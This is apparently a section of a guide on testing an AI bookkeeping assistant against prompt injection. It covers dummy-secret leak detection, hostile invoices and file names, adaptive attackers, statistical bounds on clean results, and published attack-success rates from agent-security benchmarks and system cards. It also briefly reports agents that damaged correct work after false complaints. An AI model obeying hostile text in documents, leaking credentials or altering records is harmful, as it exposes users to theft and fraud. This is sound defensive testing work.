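The execution entry changes if the script also converts the sorted invoices to another format by inserting their file names into a command line. Suppliers choose those names, so the script would be open to command injection and the folder would fail the overlap test, even though the agent's tools had not changed. The script could use library calls instead, or the web form could rename each upload to a number. Renaming would keep malicious names from reaching either the script or the model.

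### What to put in the test folder

The bookkeeper should test a copy of the set-up, with invented invoices but the same model, harness and settings.

To detect leaks, the bookkeeper plants a unique dummy secret, such as a fake password or bank number, in each sensitive place, including the rival's invoice, the payroll file and a password file outside the allowed folder. After each run, a program searches for these secrets in the tool results, the replies, the index, the suppliers' subfolders and the network log. If the fake password turns up in the tool results, the agent read a file it should not have. If the rival's bank number turns up in another supplier's subfolder, the agent leaked it. The search can miss a secret that the model has translated, split up or encoded, so finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding a match.

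To detect changes, the bookkeeper records the checksum and location of every file before and after the run. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents gives a different code. Sorting should change the invoices' locations but not their checksums. If a checksum recorded before the run is missing afterward, the agent deleted or altered a file. Outside the invoices folder, neither checksums nor locations should change.

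The hostile text should appear in file names as well as inside invoices, and the attacks should have different goals, such as reading the password file, moving a rival's invoice or changing an amount in the index. Some of the text should contain no command, like the false complaints that led agents to damage correct work in the tests by Mao and colleagues. Each hostile invoice needs an otherwise identical clean copy, because if the assistant misfiles both, the hostile text may not be the cause.

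The bookkeeper also needs a set of ordinary invoices to measure how much the controls reduce the assistant's usefulness, since an assistant that refuses every invoice would pass all the security tests. A few of these invoices should look suspicious but be genuine, such as one announcing that the supplier has changed banks. The bookkeeper records how many of them the assistant sorted correctly, how long it took and how often it asked for approval.

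### Counting reads, leaks and writes separately

Suppose six of 200 hostile invoices succeed, an attack success rate of 3%. If all six made the agent read the password file, the folder limit failed. If they made it put a rival's invoice in the wrong subfolder, the rule on moves failed. If they made it change amounts in the index, fixing the folder limit or the rule on moves would not help. The bookkeeper therefore needs separate counts of unwanted reads, leaks and writes. Counting the attempts that the harness blocked also shows how much the result depends on the harness and how much on the model.

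*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (June 2026) introduces SafeClawArena, a set of 406 attack tasks for agents like OpenClaw, which run continuously on a user's computer with access to files, credentials and outside services. Each task ran in a fresh container with marked dummy credentials. An ordinary program then searched nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages, memory files and logs, for those credentials. For attacks on memory, it checked whether the planted instruction survived a restart and affected a later conversation.

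The researchers tested five models on three platforms: OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw (a version of OpenClaw with added defences). Overall attack success rates ranged from 20.2% to 69.7%. The table shows success rates for two of the models.

| Kind of attack | Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6, SeClaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious add-ons | 54.0 | 18.0 | 67.0 | 34.0 |
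| Tampered memory or settings | 10.0 | 31.7 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| Credentials that leave the agent | 8.2 | 17.1 | 32.2 | 41.1 |
| Hostile text in documents | 17.0 | 23.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 |
| All attacks | 21.9 | 20.9 | 50.2 | 49.8 |

The defences greatly reduced attacks through add-ons for both models, but the other three kinds of attack succeeded more often, so the overall rates in the last row barely changed. With either model, an owner who never installs add-ons would have been worse off using SeClaw on these tasks. GPT-5.4 improved on all four kinds of attack, and its overall attack success rate fell from 69.7% to 21.9%.

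On SeClaw, some leaks moved into the tool call for sending notifications. OpenClaw models wrote notifications as free text and could leave out a password. SeClaw replaced this with a structured tool call that had a required message field, and some models put the password there. Much of SeClaw's improvement on add-ons came from not loading one type of add-on. Every attack using that type succeeded on the other two platforms.

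The researchers also compared each defence with the attacks it was meant to stop. SeClaw's memory checks, combined with snapshots and rollback, lowered the success rate of memory attacks by only about one percentage point, so an owner can't assume a control works just because the product's documentation lists it.

These agents had far more access than an invoice assistant, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The tasks are also variations on 24 types of attack that the researchers chose, so the percentages don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. The comparison between platforms is more useful, since every platform faced the same tasks.

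### Looking for routes nobody listed

The bookkeeper's tests cover only the routes the bookkeeper has thought of. *AgentXploit*, published in September 2026, tested whether an automated auditor could find routes on its own. The researchers collected 72 real flaws, including path traversal and command execution, from 12 open-source agent projects. They gave the auditor the code and a running copy of each project but hid the descriptions of the flaws.

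AgentXploit divides the work between two agents. The first reads the code and records possible attack paths. The second tries those paths on the running copy, using only channels an attacker would have, such as an uploaded file. If an attempt fails, it revises the attack and tries again. A separate program, rather than either agent, decides whether the attack worked.

Averaged over three runs, AgentXploit exploited 59.3% of the flaws, while Codex, using the same underlying model, exploited 38.4%. Codex reached 46.3% with the same token budget as AgentXploit, so computing effort explains part of the difference. AgentXploit's advantage was largest on the 13 flaws where the attack arrived through outside data, such as a document the agent retrieved, which is how an attack would reach the invoice assistant.

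One project supplied 22 of the 72 flaws. Excluding that project, AgentXploit succeeded on 24 of the other 50 flaws in a single run, and Codex succeeded on 14. A newer model than the GPT-5.1-Codex used here would probably find more. But AgentXploit missed about two in five known flaws, so an agent may still have flaws even if an audit finds none.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose 200 hostile invoices all fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the bookkeeper can calculate how far above. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

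(1 − *p*)^200 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A clean result in 200 trials is therefore consistent with any rate up to about 1.5%.

Even a much lower rate matters if the agent reads many hostile documents. If each hostile document has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%, and the expected number of successes is five.

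| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 hostile documents | Trials without a success needed to rule out this rate or higher, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | over 99.99% | 199 |
| 0.5% | 99.3% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

If a supplier sends a bookkeeper one hostile invoice a month, a 0.5% success rate per invoice gives about a 6% chance of at least one successful attack within a year. That may be acceptable if the worst result is a misfiled invoice, but probably not if it is a payment to a thief.

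The calculation assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of the same invoice are not independent attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode that ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes. Counting these as 720 independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate, but counting each scenario once gives 4.1%. The researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, so neither covers his.

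### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of hostile invoices shows how often those attacks work. A real attacker can discard the failures, reword the near misses and keep using whatever succeeds, so a fixed set usually understates the risk.

*AgentXploit* compares handcrafted attacks with its own on AgentDojo, an older test that specifies where the hostile text goes. The handcrafted attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time. The system's second agent, which could revise its attacks for up to 50 rounds, succeeded 79.2% of the time.

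Repetition also helps the attacker. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. Against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance over 200 attempts was still 57.1%. If attempts with a 17.8% success rate had been independent, at least one success would have been almost certain after about 25. Evidently, every attempt failed in some scenarios while an early attempt succeeded in others, so the average rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to either.

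The dishonest supplier gets little feedback from the bookkeeper's computer, perhaps only whether a payment arrives, but can install a copy of the bookkeeper's product and practise on it if they know or guess which one it is. The bookkeeper's tests should therefore include a person or automated attacker who sees each result and tries again. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company trained an automated attacker partly because its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used tests, which left little room to measure further improvement.

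### Published rates for current models

Developers' system cards give a rough idea of how often a model follows hostile text. The figures below come from cards published between May and October 2026. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, and Digital Applied (2026) reports those for coding. The other Claude results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the GPT-6 Sol figure comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

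| Model | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | browser, each attempt counted, extended thinking on | 31.5% without extra safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | coding, attacker adapts, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | the same coding test | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | general test by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | the same Gray Swan test | 2.0% |
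| Claude Opus 5 | browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | instructions hidden in outside content | about 2.9% |

OpenAI published its result for GPT-6 Sol on October 7, 2026, as a robustness score of 97.13%, so the table shows the remainder, about 2.9%. The model scored 99.99% against direct injection, but an invoice assistant mostly faces indirect injection. If the 2.9% rate applied to invoices, an attacker who sent one hostile invoice a month would have about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once within a year.

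Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. But *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), from Digital Matters, reports that the model's resistance got worse for text that users paste in. A bookkeeper who copies an invoice into the chat may therefore face more risk than one who lets the read tool open it.

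The rates have fallen, but the table can't be used to rank the developers because their tests differ. Even for one model, Opus 4.8, the figures range from 0.5% to 31.5%. Some tests count each attempt, while others count a scenario as lost if any attempt succeeds, which gives a higher figure for the same behaviour. The 0% for Opus 5 is impressive, but even if the 129 scenarios were independent, seeing no successful attacks would leave an upper bound of about 2.3% on the true rate.

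None of the settings in the table is a folder of invoices, so the bookkeeper still has to run the local tests. PromptArmor's commercial test, *FrontierBreach*, is closer to office work. Its tasks include analysing a bond portfolio, and it checks for stolen data and unauthorised changes to systems. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but its result is another reason not to assume a model is immune because no attack succeeded in one test.

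### When to redo the threat model

The threat model describes one arrangement of tools, files, people and programs. Some changes to that arrangement affect only part of the model, while others require repeating most of the tests.

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A new or updated tool | its inventory row, the folder-limit tests and the overlap test |
| A wider allowed folder, or more sensitive files inside it | assets, leaks and damage, with new dummy secrets |
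| A new person or website that can add files | adversaries, and the trials with hostile text |
| A new sync program, script or other reader of the agent's files | leaks, damage and routes to execution |
| A different model | all trials with hostile text, and the ordinary invoices |
| A new defence or a major harness update | all the separate counts, in case a leak has moved |
| Fewer approval prompts | damage and remaining risk, with trials in which nobody intervenes |
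| A newly published attack on a similar agent | the trials, with a safe version of that attack added |

A change of model is easy to overlook because the tools and folders stay the same. Suppose the bookkeeper switches to a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the separate Gray Swan test, mostly when it operated a graphical interface. That weakness may not matter for an assistant with only file tools, but the bookkeeper can't know without repeating the trials.

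The harness may also switch models automatically, as Copilot CLI can on its "Auto" setting, or send part of a task to a cheaper model. The bookkeeper should select a specific model version where the product allows it, and record the version with every test result.
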